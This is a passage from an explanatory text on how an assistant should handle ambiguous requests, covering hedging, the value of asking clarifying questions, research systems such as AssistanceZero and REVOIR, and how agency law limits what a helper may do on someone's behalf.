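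An action that is a good hedge in one position can be useless in another. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) illustrates this with a robot hand that a person is steering towards one of two objects. If both objects are ahead of the hand, moving forward helps whichever one the person wants. If the hand is directly between them, moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the robot can do nothing useful until it knows more.

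### Robots that help before they know the goal

When Javdani and colleagues were writing, many assistive robots predicted the person's goal and then helped with that goal alone. The researchers instead built a robot arm that considered every object the person might want. For each possible movement, it worked out how much effort it would then take to finish the job for each object, and weighted each amount by the probability that the person wanted that object. It chose the movement with the lowest total. This is an expected-utility calculation that minimises effort instead of maximising benefit. To keep the calculation manageable, the robot assumed it would learn the true goal at the next moment, a shortcut called hindsight optimisation.

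They compared it with a conventional robot that picked the most probable object and blended its movements with the person's, helping more as the hand got closer to an object. Ten people, all with robotics experience, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system. Half used the conventional system first.

People picked up the objects faster and used the joysticks less with the new system, which helped with all the goals at once, than with the conventional one. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.006 for time and 0.021 for joystick use). But people didn't like the new system more. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave the conventional one an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the new one 4.1. When asked which they preferred, on a scale from 1 (the conventional system) to 7 (the new one), with 4 meaning no preference, they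 averaged 2.9. These ratings show no preference for the new system, though they come from too few people to reliably show that the conventional one was preferred.

The comments suggest why. One person got faster with practice but still disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Some who preferred the new system let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object, while those who preferred the conventional one often pushed against the robot's movements. The researchers had included a penalty for departing from the person's commands, but it evidently didn't capture how much some people valued being in control. A hedge can be the best action by the robot's calculation and still be the wrong choice if the calculation leaves out something the person cares about.

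The speed advantage is also hard to attribute to hedging alone, because the new system helped from the start, whereas the conventional one gave no help until the hand was close enough to an object. A robot that acted on its best guess from the start might have gained some of the same advantage.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) reports this study again, along with two larger ones. In one, 23 people used a robot arm for a feeding task, and ratings were again mixed. In the other, 28 people shared a gift-wrapping task with a robot. This seems to be the study already published in *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016).

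In the gift-wrapping job, the person and the robot had separate tasks but shared objects that only one of them could use at a time. The robot had to choose its next action without knowing which object the person would reach for. If the person seemed about to take one of two boxes, for example, the robot could start on a third. Pellegrinelli and colleagues report that a robot that weighed all the person's possible goals caused fewer collisions and less waiting than one that predicted a single goal and acted on it.

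The result looks weaker in the later paper. The reduction in waiting was significant only compared with a robot that worked in a fixed order, and the whole job took longer than with the robot that predicted a single goal. A robot that stays out of the way of everything the person might do next may have to do its own tasks in an inefficient order. Which system is better therefore depends on how bad a collision is compared with a delay.

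### Unlocking doors and digging foundations

Later programs applied the same idea to spoken requests and to much larger sets of goals. CLIPS, a puzzle assistant that Tan and colleagues described in 2024, also chooses the move with the lowest expected cost. In one puzzle, a person who wants one of several coloured gems asks CLIPS to unlock a red door. There are two red doors, and only one of them leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. CLIPS unlocks that one, and can do so without working out which gem the person wants.

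The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 such puzzles and asked 100 people to judge the same situations. CLIPS gave the person's true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the human judges. Yet 97% of the actions it chose were among the best ways to help, compared with 83% for the judges. Helping well was evidently easier than identifying the goal, because different goals often called for the same key or door.

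CLIPS also did better than programs that ignored the person's words (whose plans were 68% longer) or their movements (26% longer). But those programs used the same rule for choosing actions and differed only in how they inferred the goal, so the experiment shows the benefit of better credences. Measuring the benefit of hedging would require comparing CLIPS with a program that has the same credences but pursues only the most probable goal.

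With four gems, a program can consider every goal in turn. But *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a building task in the video game Minecraft that has more than 10 to the power of 400 possible goals. The person could see a plan of the house but the assistant couldn't, so it had to work out how to help by watching what the person built.

With so many possible houses, no single one is likely to be right. The assistant estimated, for each position on the site, the probability of each kind of block the person might want there. It could be nearly sure about one block while having little idea about the whole house. Each correct change to the site earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, so a change with a probability x of being correct was worth x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1, on average. Considered on its own, a change was therefore worth making whenever it was more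 likely to be right than wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant needs to know very little about the goal to dig the foundation but a lot to add the final decorations.

They first tried a common training method, proximal policy optimisation, which required the assistant to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to avoid mistakes by building little or nothing, which didn't help the person. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. One part of the program learns to predict the goal and what the person will do next, and another uses these predictions to plan.

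In simulations with a program standing in for the person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of actions the simulated person needed, counted as blocks placed or broken, from 245 to 179. The researchers also tested an assistant that, like autocomplete, acted only when it was confident what the person would do next. It built about 2% of the house, and the simulated person still needed 240 actions. The two assistants were trained differently, so waiting for confidence explains only part of the gap.

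Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert.

People particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, when it made the walls too tall, the person broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant removed the rest. Acting on a guess worked well here partly because the assistant could remove a wrong block in one action, so it never faced a permanent loss like that of the signed reports.

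## When to ask the speaker first

The helper in the office can also ask, "Do you want everything from past years gone, or only the drafts?" Asking is another action, so the helper can compare its expected utility with that of deleting or moving the files. The only difference is that the value of asking comes from what the helper does after hearing the answer.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the speaker answers truthfully and asking has no downside for anyone. The helper can't predict whether she will say she wants everything gone or only the drafts, but will score 10 either way by following her answer.

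If the helper doesn't ask, its best action is to move the files to the recoverable folder, which has an expected utility of 8.1. Getting an answer raises the expected utility to 10, so the answer is worth 1.9. In an office without such a folder, the best action is to delete only the drafts, which has an expected utility of 5.8, so the answer is worth 4.2.

Decision theorists call this the value of information: the gain in expected utility from learning something before acting, before the cost of learning it is subtracted. For a question with several possible answers, it is

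value of asking = (the sum, over all answers, of the chance of that answer × the expected utility of the best action after it) − (the expected utility of the best action now)

The helper should ask if the expected benefit of asking is greater than the penalty for asking. If the speaker is in a meeting and the penalty for calling her out is 3, the helper should ask in the office without the folder but not in the office with it.

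The figures 1.9 and 4.2 are also the average regrets of moving the files and deleting only the drafts, respectively. A truthful answer removes all the regret, so its value equals the regret the helper would otherwise expect.

This is why a good hedge lowers the value of asking. The folder greatly improves what the helper can do without knowing what the speaker meant, but it is no use once the helper knows, because under each reading some other action is better. A helper who is reluctant to interrupt should therefore look for a hedge first.

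The value of asking depends on how reliable the answer is. Suppose the speaker is in a hurry and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever reading is true. If she says "everything", the helper's credence in the broad reading rises to 0.63 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.955. That is barely high enough to justify permanent deletion, and using the folder is still better if there is one.

| | Office with the folder | Office without it |
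|---|---|---|
| Best expected utility without asking | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Value of an answer that is always right | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Value of an answer that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.73 | 0.48 |

Asking the hurried speaker is more valuable when the helper can use the folder, because the helper can then safely act on an answer that is only probably right.

A helper can always ignore an answer, so asking a question can't make the expected result worse, provided that the helper revises its credences correctly and the question changes only what the helper knows. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give the standard proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. But questions often have other effects. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that they take time, delay the work and can make the helper look incompetent to a superior. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026),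 in *Value of Information*, add that a question may ask for private information, such as medical symptoms.

An answer can also be worth more than it gains on a single request. If the speaker makes the same request every month and always means the same thing by it, one answer gains 1.9 each time, or 22.8 over a year. Her answer is just as useful for choosing what to do if she only makes up her mind when the helper asks.

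### Why reducing uncertainty is the wrong aim

A question is useful only if its answer could change what the helper does, no matter how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose the helper thinks the three possible cut-off dates for "old" are about equally likely, whichever files the speaker means. Asking for the exact date would settle that uncertainty, but the office filed no reports between those dates, so the helper would do the same thing whatever the answer.

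Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. Entropy is measured in bits, and two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit. A question's information gain is the amount by which asking it is expected to reduce entropy.

| Question | Information gain | Value with the folder | Value without it |
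|---|---|---|---|
| "Which cut-off date do you mean?" | about 1.6 bits | 0 | 0 |
| "Everything, or only the drafts?" | about 0.9 bits | 1.9 | 4.2 |

A helper who went by information gain would ask about the date first.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks a program for a picture of a family having breakfast. The program could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, no matter how many breakfasts are possible.

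Another common rule is to ask whenever confidence in the best guess is below some threshold, such as 90%. This goes wrong because it ignores how much an answer is worth. In the office without the folder, a helper who gives the broad reading a credence of 0.96 should delete everything if it can't ask, with an expected utility of 5.6. A truthful answer would raise that to 10, so it is worth 4.4. At a credence of 0.7, the answer was worth only 4.2. Yet a helper with a 90% threshold would ask at 0.7 and permanently delete everything without asking at 0.96.

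Asking the speaker is worth most, about 5.7, at a credence of about 0.948, where deleting everything and deleting only the drafts are equally good. The value of asking depends on how unsure the helper is about what to do, and the helper can be most unsure about that when it is fairly sure what the speaker meant.

| Rule | When the helper asks | What the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Its credence in the best guess is below a set level | How bad each mistake would be, and what asking costs |
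| Information gain | A question would remove enough uncertainty | Whether any answer would change the action |
| Value of information | The expected improvement is more than the cost | Nothing in principle, but it needs payoffs as well as credences |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain equals the value of information in the special case where asking has no downside and the only utility is the logarithm of the credence the helper ends up giving to the true reading. Information gain is thus a sensible aim for someone who only has to find out what the speaker meant, such as a historian reading old letters, but the helper also has to decide what to do with the files.

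Information gain can still be a good practical guide when nearly everything the helper might learn bears on the task. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions for programs that handle retail and airline requests. They rewarded it for questions whose answers made the user's true goal look more probable. Across five such programs, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about one question per task. The "true goal" was a description of the task, so there was little irrelevant detail to ask about.

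Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, came closer to measuring a question's value by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct final answer. A question like the one about the cut-off date would earn no reward, because the reply would not change the answer.

When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions that programs could ask, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. This doesn't contradict the proof that free information can't hurt, because the proof applies to a helper who can ignore what it doesn't need. The researchers think that a long exchange distracted the programs from the details that mattered.

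### How people decide whether to ask

When deciding whether to ask, people seem to consider both how uncertain they are and the downsides of each option. In February 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues reported two experiments that tested this. In one, 125 people read short scenes, such as one in which a customer walks into a bar and asks, "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list only the soft drinks, list only the cocktails, list everything or ask which kind the customer wanted. The menu had either two or four drinks of each kind. In some cases the customer was equally likely to want either kind, and in others the customer almost certainly wanted one of them.

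Listing everything is a hedge. It is sure to include what the customer wants, but it takes longer. With the short menu, people listed everything more often when they didn't know what the customer wanted, but they were no more likely to ask. With the long menu, they asked more often when they didn't know, but were no more likely to list everything. People hedged instead of asking when the hedge took little time, as in the office with the folder.

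The researchers modelled these choices with expected regret, scoring a partial list 1 if it was the right one and 0 if not, and a full list 1 minus the effort of giving it. They estimated from people's choices that this effort was about 0.11 for the short menu and 0.32 for the long one. They also estimated that people put the chance of the less likely preference at 0.17 when they had a good idea what the customer wanted, and at 0.49 when they didn't.

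| | Best reply without asking | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Short menu, preference fairly clear | Full list | 0.11 |
| Short menu, preference unclear | Full list | 0.11 |
| Long menu, preference fairly clear | Partial list | 0.17 |
| Long menu, preference unclear | Full list | 0.32 |

With the short menu, being unsure adds nothing to the regret, because the full list is the best reply either way. The chance of asking then rises smoothly with the regret:

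chance of asking = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−3.6 × (regret − 0.18)))

This gives about 44% for the two short-menu cases, 49% for the long menu when the preference is fairly clear, and 62% when it isn't. The model predicted people's choices significantly better than versions that left out either the effort of listing or the uncertainty. It did not predict that people who gave a partial list when they were unsure tended to choose whichever kind of drink the scene had mentioned last.

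The other experiment was about requests for action, like the one for a pot from the cabinet. In it, 120 people rated how likely they would be to do each of several things, including asking the speaker. The researchers varied the number of possibilities from one to three, and whether a mistake would be minor (opening the wrong cabinet) or serious (breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer).

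Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was any uncertainty, but more uncertainty changed them by only an estimated 0.03 points, and a change of more than about 5 points in either direction was unlikely. If the cabinets are equally likely, a guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three, so the value of asking should be a third higher with three. Ratings for acting without asking did keep falling as the possibilities increased, though part of that fall may only reflect that people had more cabinets to divide their ratings between.

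A rational helper asks whenever the answer is worth more than the effort of asking. If asking a friend in the same kitchen takes almost no effort, two cabinets are already enough to justify it and a third changes nothing, so the flat ratings for asking are less irrational than they look. Higher stakes did raise the ratings, but only by about 4.5 points. People responded to the stakes as the theory predicts, but much less than they responded to whether there was any doubt.

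Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't fit their model to this experiment. They would have needed a common scale for comparing a few wasted seconds with a broken door, and they know of no obvious one. They also didn't vary how inconvenient it was to ask, for example by putting people under time pressure.

### A program that prices its questions

Engineers have built the calculation into programs that use language models, including one that Dong and colleagues described in January 2026.

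1. It lists the things the user may want and has a language model give each one a probability.
2. It considers a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how the answer would change the probabilities.
4. It works out how well it could do after each answer, averages these results, and subtracts both what it could achieve by acting now and the cost of the question.
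5. It asks the question with the highest result, if that is above zero, and then starts again. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks: guessing which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnosing one of 15 illnesses, recommending flights, and shopping online from vague instructions. Guessing the right animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. They compared the method with programs that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, asked when they judged it necessary, or asked until their confidence reached a threshold.

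One pair of dialogues shows why the stakes matter. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05, and the confidence threshold was 90%. In the animal game, the new program correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, with only 55% confidence. The program with the threshold needed seventeen questions to reach the same guess. In the medical case, the program with the threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, while the new program asked thirteen and correctly diagnosed constipation. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so the overall scores are better evidence.

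With the language model GPT-4.1, the new method had a combined score of 14.14 for ten animal games and one diagnosis when each question took 0.01 off the score. The best confidence threshold scored 11.49. A program that always asked twenty questions about the animal and ten about the illness scored 14.40, because the deduction was so small. When the deduction rose to 0.05, that program fell to 6.00, while the new method scored 9.07 and the best program with a fixed number of questions scored 8.30. The main advantage of the new method is that nobody has to find the right number of questions for each task by trial and error.

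The program did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 but lost by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, compared with 0 for never asking. A program that correctly estimated the value of its questions could not, on average, do worse than never asking, so this one must have overestimated the value of some answers. The researchers found that the models' probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for illnesses, which may be part of the reason.

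The researchers also chose the penalty for asking a question themselves, and it was the same for the tenth question as for the first. People probably mind the tenth question more.

The program looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop asking too early. Suppose the office without the folder may have nightly backups. The helper thinks there is an 80% chance that the backups are running and, separately, an 80% chance that they include the signed reports. A wrong deletion scores 5 if both are true and −100 otherwise. Deleting everything is the best action only if the helper is at least 91% sure that it could restore the reports. One encouraging answer raises that probability from 64% to 80%, which is too low, so neither question is worth asking alone. Two encouraging answers would make deleting everything the best action, worth 8.5 instead of the 5.8 the helper could expect without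 them. The chance of getting both is 64%, so asking both questions is worth about 1.7, but a helper who considers one question at a time will ask neither.

### REVOIR and the value of being corrected

REVOIR, a program that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, also looks one step ahead, but it can handle open-ended questions and answers. A language model proposes five things the user may have meant and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then writes five possible questions. For each question, the program simulates the user's reply under each of the five meanings, revises its scores and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks a question only if the best one rates higher than acting now.

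The researchers tested it on questions that have several correct answers, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", where the answer depends on which version of the film someone means. Another language model played the user and knew the intended meaning. The results below are from tests with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, for conversations that ended with the program's answer.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness (0 to 1) |
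|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until uncertainty is below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Ask by information gain (best setting) | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| REVOIR (best setting) | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Already knows the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The gap between REVOIR and the version that used information gain is small. The difference is clearer when both could use long messages. REVOIR still stopped after 5.6 questions, while the other version asked 9.1 and scored slightly lower, at 0.536. It kept asking because it was still uncertain, even though the answers had stopped helping. One rival beat REVOIR, with 0.564, by generating twenty possible next moves and taking a majority vote on whether to ask, but it used more than three times as much text.

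In a separate test, REVOIR had to plan meals for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With some example users to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A program that other researchers had specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a program that always asked.

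These comparisons usually assume that the helper gets only one chance to act. In ordinary life, the speaker can often say "No, the other one," so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reran the test and let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. REVOIR adds the value of a possible correction to the value of acting now. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability it assigns to the most likely meaning. For the helper in the office, that chance would be 0.3.

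With the longest messages allowed, REVOIR now asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and received 1.3 corrections, so the user clarified 3.9 times in all. Correctness was about the same. The version that used information gain asked 8.5 questions and still needed 1.7 corrections. With the shortest messages, REVOIR asked fewer questions than before, but total clarifications rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

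The reason is simple. A question always takes some of the speaker's time, whereas a correction takes time only if the helper was wrong. Let c be the cost of asking and k the total cost of a mistake that the speaker then corrects. If the helper's best guess has a credence of p and the speaker always notices a mistake, asking is worthwhile only if

c < (1 − p) × k

In the office with nightly backups, wrongly deleting everything scores 5 instead of 10, so k is 5. At a credence of 0.7, the helper should ask only if c, the loss from asking, is less than 1.5. If k is no greater than c, asking first is never better than acting. This may be true when someone brings a mug of tea to a colleague who wanted coffee. Permanently deleting the signed reports is the opposite extreme, because no correction can bring them back.

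But speakers don't always notice mistakes. To check the simulated user, nine people from the researchers' university read 90 of the conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdict, or the majority verdict when several people judged the same conversation, matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, leaving out one tie. But they agreed with only 8 of the simulated user's 18 rejections. In several of the disagreements, people found the answer satisfactory even though it conflicted with what they were supposed to have meant. A real speaker might have accepted those answers and never corrected them, so the experiment may make relying on corrections look safer than it is.

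The researchers also tried a simulated user who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did well. But it assigned no penalty to messages under a set length, so the tests hardly measured how annoying an interruption is. The researchers say tests with real users should come next.

Pranav M R and colleagues ran such a test of their own program, which they trained on simulated users to ask about missing details of a picture. In 456 sessions, 76 people used either the trained program or the original to recreate reference images. With the trained program, they got closer matches with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that a program can learn from simulated users to ask better questions of real ones. It is weaker evidence on whether to choose questions by value or by information gain, because the training reward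 was the share of missing details that the program recovered, and weighting the details by importance barely changed the scores.

### Thinking harder and asking less

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked fewer questions when it reasoned more. They used an ordinary prompt that let the model choose between asking and answering. Above the low reasoning setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only a little and not consistently. The researchers think the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask. They saw similar trends in other small models, but larger ones may behave differently.

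Asking less isn't always a mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering at once, with some reasoning, than by any of the methods that asked questions. It covered several meanings in one reply, which left little for a question to add. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and several television versions. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, though, and someone who wanted one name might see the length as a drawback.

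Deciding when to ask is also a separate skill from asking well. Li and colleagues tested this with a set of questions about financial tables. A model with an ordinary prompt asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After training, a model of the same size asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.

### Actions that bring evidence

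The helper can get evidence from other actions besides asking. If it opens the folder to start on the drafts, it may find no signed reports from past years. The two readings then cover the same files, so the helper doesn't need to ask. Or it may find the signed reports in a carefully labelled archive, which suggests that somebody wants to keep them.

The speaker's reactions are another source. Suppose the helper in the office deletes only the drafts and leaves a note: "I've deleted the drafts and kept the signed reports. Let me know if you want those gone too." If she wanted everything gone and says so promptly, the helper can finish the job, and the result scores 9 instead of 4. Let s be the chance that she replies if she wanted everything gone. The expected utility of deleting the drafts and leaving the note is

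0.7 × (4 + 5s) + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 + 3.5s

Moving the files scores 8.1, so the note is better if s is above about 0.66. If s is 0.9, the note scores 8.95, and asking first is better only if asking lowers the score by less than 1.05. Deleting the drafts was the weaker action when the helper considered only its immediate result, but it becomes the better one because of what the speaker may say next.

Her silence is also evidence. If she would have replied 90% of the time when she meant the broad reading, and has no reason to reply when she meant the narrow one, getting no reply lowers the credence in the broad reading from 0.7 to 0.07 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.19.

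Researchers who build assistants handle uncertainty about what a person wants in two ways. In reward learning, the assistant first learns what the person wants from examples or ratings, and then acts. In assistance games, which Shah and colleagues compared with reward learning in 2020, it learns while it acts. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Their Minecraft assistant worked this way, treating the person's corrections as evidence of the goal.

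A practical drawback of learning everything first, as Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) point out in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, is that people often have to specify what they want before training begins, when they know least about what the machine needs to be told. They propose letting people convey their goals during the task, by responding to what the machine does. In the office, the speaker may not realise that "old reports" is ambiguous until she sees the note.

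REVOIR is still partly a two-stage system. In the meal-planning test, it had to ask all its questions before making a plan, which its creators list as a limitation. A helper that can switch between asking and planning could put off a question about the signed reports until it has found some.

Learning only from people's actions is harder than learning from their answers, because people don't act just to be informative. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) studies an assistant that works repeatedly with the same person and sees only that person's actions. The paper gives the first methods proven to make such an assistant learn efficiently, measured against the best the two could have achieved together.

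Over time, working out what the speaker meant and choosing what to do can't be completely separate tasks. The payoffs influence which action the helper takes, the action influences what evidence the helper gets, and the evidence changes the helper's credences about what the speaker meant. The payoffs therefore affect the credences only indirectly, through the evidence.

A helper who gets no reply to the note also has to consider why. If the speaker is on holiday and hasn't seen the note, the helper's credence in the broad reading is still 0.7, and the helper should move the signed reports to the folder until the speaker gets back.

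## Whether a helper may do what no reading asks for

When the speaker comes back from holiday, she may ask what gave the helper the right to move the signed reports. If she meant everything from past years, she had asked the helper to delete them, and if she meant only the drafts, she hadn't asked the helper to touch the signed reports at all. She didn't ask for them to be put in a folder on either reading.

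Behind her complaint is a general argument against hedging, the argument from authority:

1. A helper may do only what the speaker has authorised.
2. A request authorises only what it asks for.
3. A hedge may be something that no reading of the request asks for.
4. So the helper may have no authority for a hedge, even one with the highest expected utility.

The argument has some force even if all the helper's payoffs are right, because it is about who gets to decide, not how well things turn out. If your neighbour repaints your fence without asking, you can object even if you like the colour.

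But that doesn't justify carrying out the most probable reading. The speaker authorised permanent deletion of the signed reports only if the broad reading is correct, so at a credence of 0.7 in that reading, a helper who deletes everything has a 30% chance of destroying the reports without permission. A helper who moves everything is just as likely to be acting on the reports without permission, but can put them back.

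### Doing less, doing it reversibly and doing something else

The third premise is only partly true of the folder. The table compares moving the files with two other things the helper might do.

| Action | If she wanted everything gone | If she wanted only the drafts gone |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the drafts | Less than she asked | Exactly what she asked |
| Move everything from past years to the folder | What she asked, done reversibly | The drafts done reversibly, plus a move she didn't ask for |
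| Index the signed reports | Something else | Something else |

A request for a whole job normally covers its parts, so a helper who deletes only the drafts has permission on both readings. But doing less can still be a failure. In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt recounts a New Zealand case in which a bank refused to make a payment its customer had ordered. The bank reasonably believed that the payment would help someone commit a breach of trust, but it had no evidence of actual wrongdoing, and the court held that its belief was no defence.

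Doing the job reversibly is usually easy to defend as well. A speaker who wanted the files gone loses little if the helper moves them to another folder instead, and she can still change her mind. But if she wanted nobody to be able to recover them, for instance because they contained medical records, moving them to a folder that anyone in the office can open would defeat the purpose.

If the narrow reading is correct, the helper has moved the signed reports without being asked to. The payoff of 6 for this outcome accounts for the trouble of putting them back but not for any resentment that the helper touched them. Suppose that resentment lowers the payoff by *a* points. Moving everything then has an expected utility of 8.1 − 0.3*a*, against 5.8 for deleting only the drafts, so it is still the better choice as long as *a* is below about 7.7. At that point the payoff under the narrow reading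 would be about −1.7, which means the speaker would rather the helper had done nothing. Most people don't mind a moved file that much, but someone whose colleagues need the signed reports that afternoon might.

A strict limit on authority is hard to apply when the helper doesn't know what the speaker permitted. People who see authority this way will reject this calculation, because they think a lack of permission rules an action out instead of just counting against it. But if the helper may act only when certain of having permission, it can delete the drafts but can't deliver anything when the speaker says "Give Kim the report" and there are two Kims. Letting it act whenever it probably has permission would allow it to permanently delete everything at a credence of 0.7, which a limit on its powers was supposed to prevent.

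### What the law lets an agent do

The law of agency answers these questions for people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers, auctioneers and banks. Lawyers call the speaker the principal and the helper the agent. A widely used statement of the American rules is section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces and explains the section.

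Under this section, a helper has authority to do whatever the speaker's words or conduct designate or imply, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A driver whose job is to take a package across the country can buy petrol on the speaker's behalf, although nobody mentioned it, but not a games console, because no reasonable person would think the delivery called for one. The second premise of the argument from authority is therefore false in law, since a request authorises a good deal that the speaker didn't ask for.

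Section 2.02 also makes authority depend on what the helper reasonably understands about the speaker's words and objectives. If the helper knows what the speaker means by a phrase, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the helper's position would take the words in context, including any circumstances the helper has notice of and the helper's duty of loyalty to the speaker. Leth, by contrast, thinks people use publicly available meaning to hold each other responsible. If a speaker asks for "the usual room" and the helper has seen "Elm" in the speaker's calendar, the calendar counts under section 2.02, even if the speaker doesn't know the helper saw it.

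Whether a helper may do something depends on what the helper knows when deciding how to act, not just on what it knew when the request was made. Suppose the speaker says "Delete the old reports" on Monday, and on Wednesday the helper learns that an auditor has asked to see them. A helper who deletes them on Thursday can't justify it by what the words would reasonably have meant on Monday.

A helper can exceed her authority by doing exactly what the words describe. In one of the casebook's exercises, a photographer lets her business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and the manager understands that she may not make any other agreement on the photographer's behalf. One cheque has a printed notice on the back that endorsing it releases the publisher from all claims. Endorsing cheques is the manager's job, but she has no reason to think the photographer wanted to give up her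 claims. The section's test suggests that the manager has no authority to release them.

An older rule protects helpers who misunderstood a request. It is named after *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. In *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), a judge of the Superior Court of New York City restated it: if the speaker's language is ambiguous and the helper honestly adopts a "permissible construction", the speaker can't disown the result because she meant something else. The helper doesn't have to show this construction was the most probable.

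The New York case fit the rule awkwardly because the helpers themselves had written the ambiguous words. Ship brokers had cabled a shipowner an offer for his ship to carry cargo to Bombay at 25 cents a case, with "sufficient cargo ballasting Calcutta" at 21 and a half. The owner accepted, taking this to mean that all the cargo would go to Bombay except the 25,000 cases needed as ballast for the onward voyage. The brokers' contract let the charterers unload only 25,000 cases at Bombay and take the rest to Calcutta at the lower rate, and the owner sued for the $2,655 he said he had lost. The court found for the brokers but called the question close. It added that they would have had no liability if the owner had written the phrase.

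The rule settles who bears the loss after an honest misunderstanding, but it doesn't make the helper's choice a good one. The UK Supreme Court explains that it applies only if the helper acted reasonably in relying on their understanding of the request. The judgment quotes Robert Goff, an appeal judge, who said in an earlier case that if an ambiguity is obvious on the face of a document, it may well be right for the helper to have it clarified before acting, "if time permits", especially with modern communications.

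Courts can disagree about when the doubt is obvious enough. In a 1920s case, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked him whether he had made a mistake. The House of Lords decided that the bank had not breached its duty of care, though it didn't question that banks have such a duty in these cases.

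### Mr Gardenhire's escrow letter

The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970) is about a helper who carried out one reading of a request when they noticed, or should have noticed, that it had two.

In February 1962, William Gardenhire and his former wife, Hazel Anne Feldman, sold their interest in some land in Cochise County, Arizona, to a couple named Dunlap for $18,000. The Dunlaps would pay $5,000 at once and the rest in monthly instalments of $200 or more. Phoenix Title was the escrow agent, a neutral company that receives the buyers' money and pays it out as the sellers have instructed.

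Gardenhire, who lived in South Carolina, wrote to the company with instructions on 30 March 1962. From his half of the down payment, the company was to pay Feldman $1,825 that he owed her under a court order, deduct his half of the sellers' costs and send him the rest. It was then to pay her his share of each monthly instalment, as partial support for their three children, until it had paid out the entire balance, the children were no longer dependent, or he gave further notice. He promised 60 days' written notice before ending the arrangement.

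In 1963 the Dunlaps paid off everything they still owed at once, as their contract allowed. On 24 July the company paid Feldman $9,749.31. (The opinion gives this figure both for the whole remaining balance and for the amount she received, so it isn't clear how much of it was Gardenhire's share.)

A year later, Gardenhire went to see his children. Feldman told him she didn't know where they were. He found out from the welfare department that the authorities had taken them from her and placed them in foster homes. He then tried to cancel his instructions, but the company replied that it had paid her all the money the previous summer.

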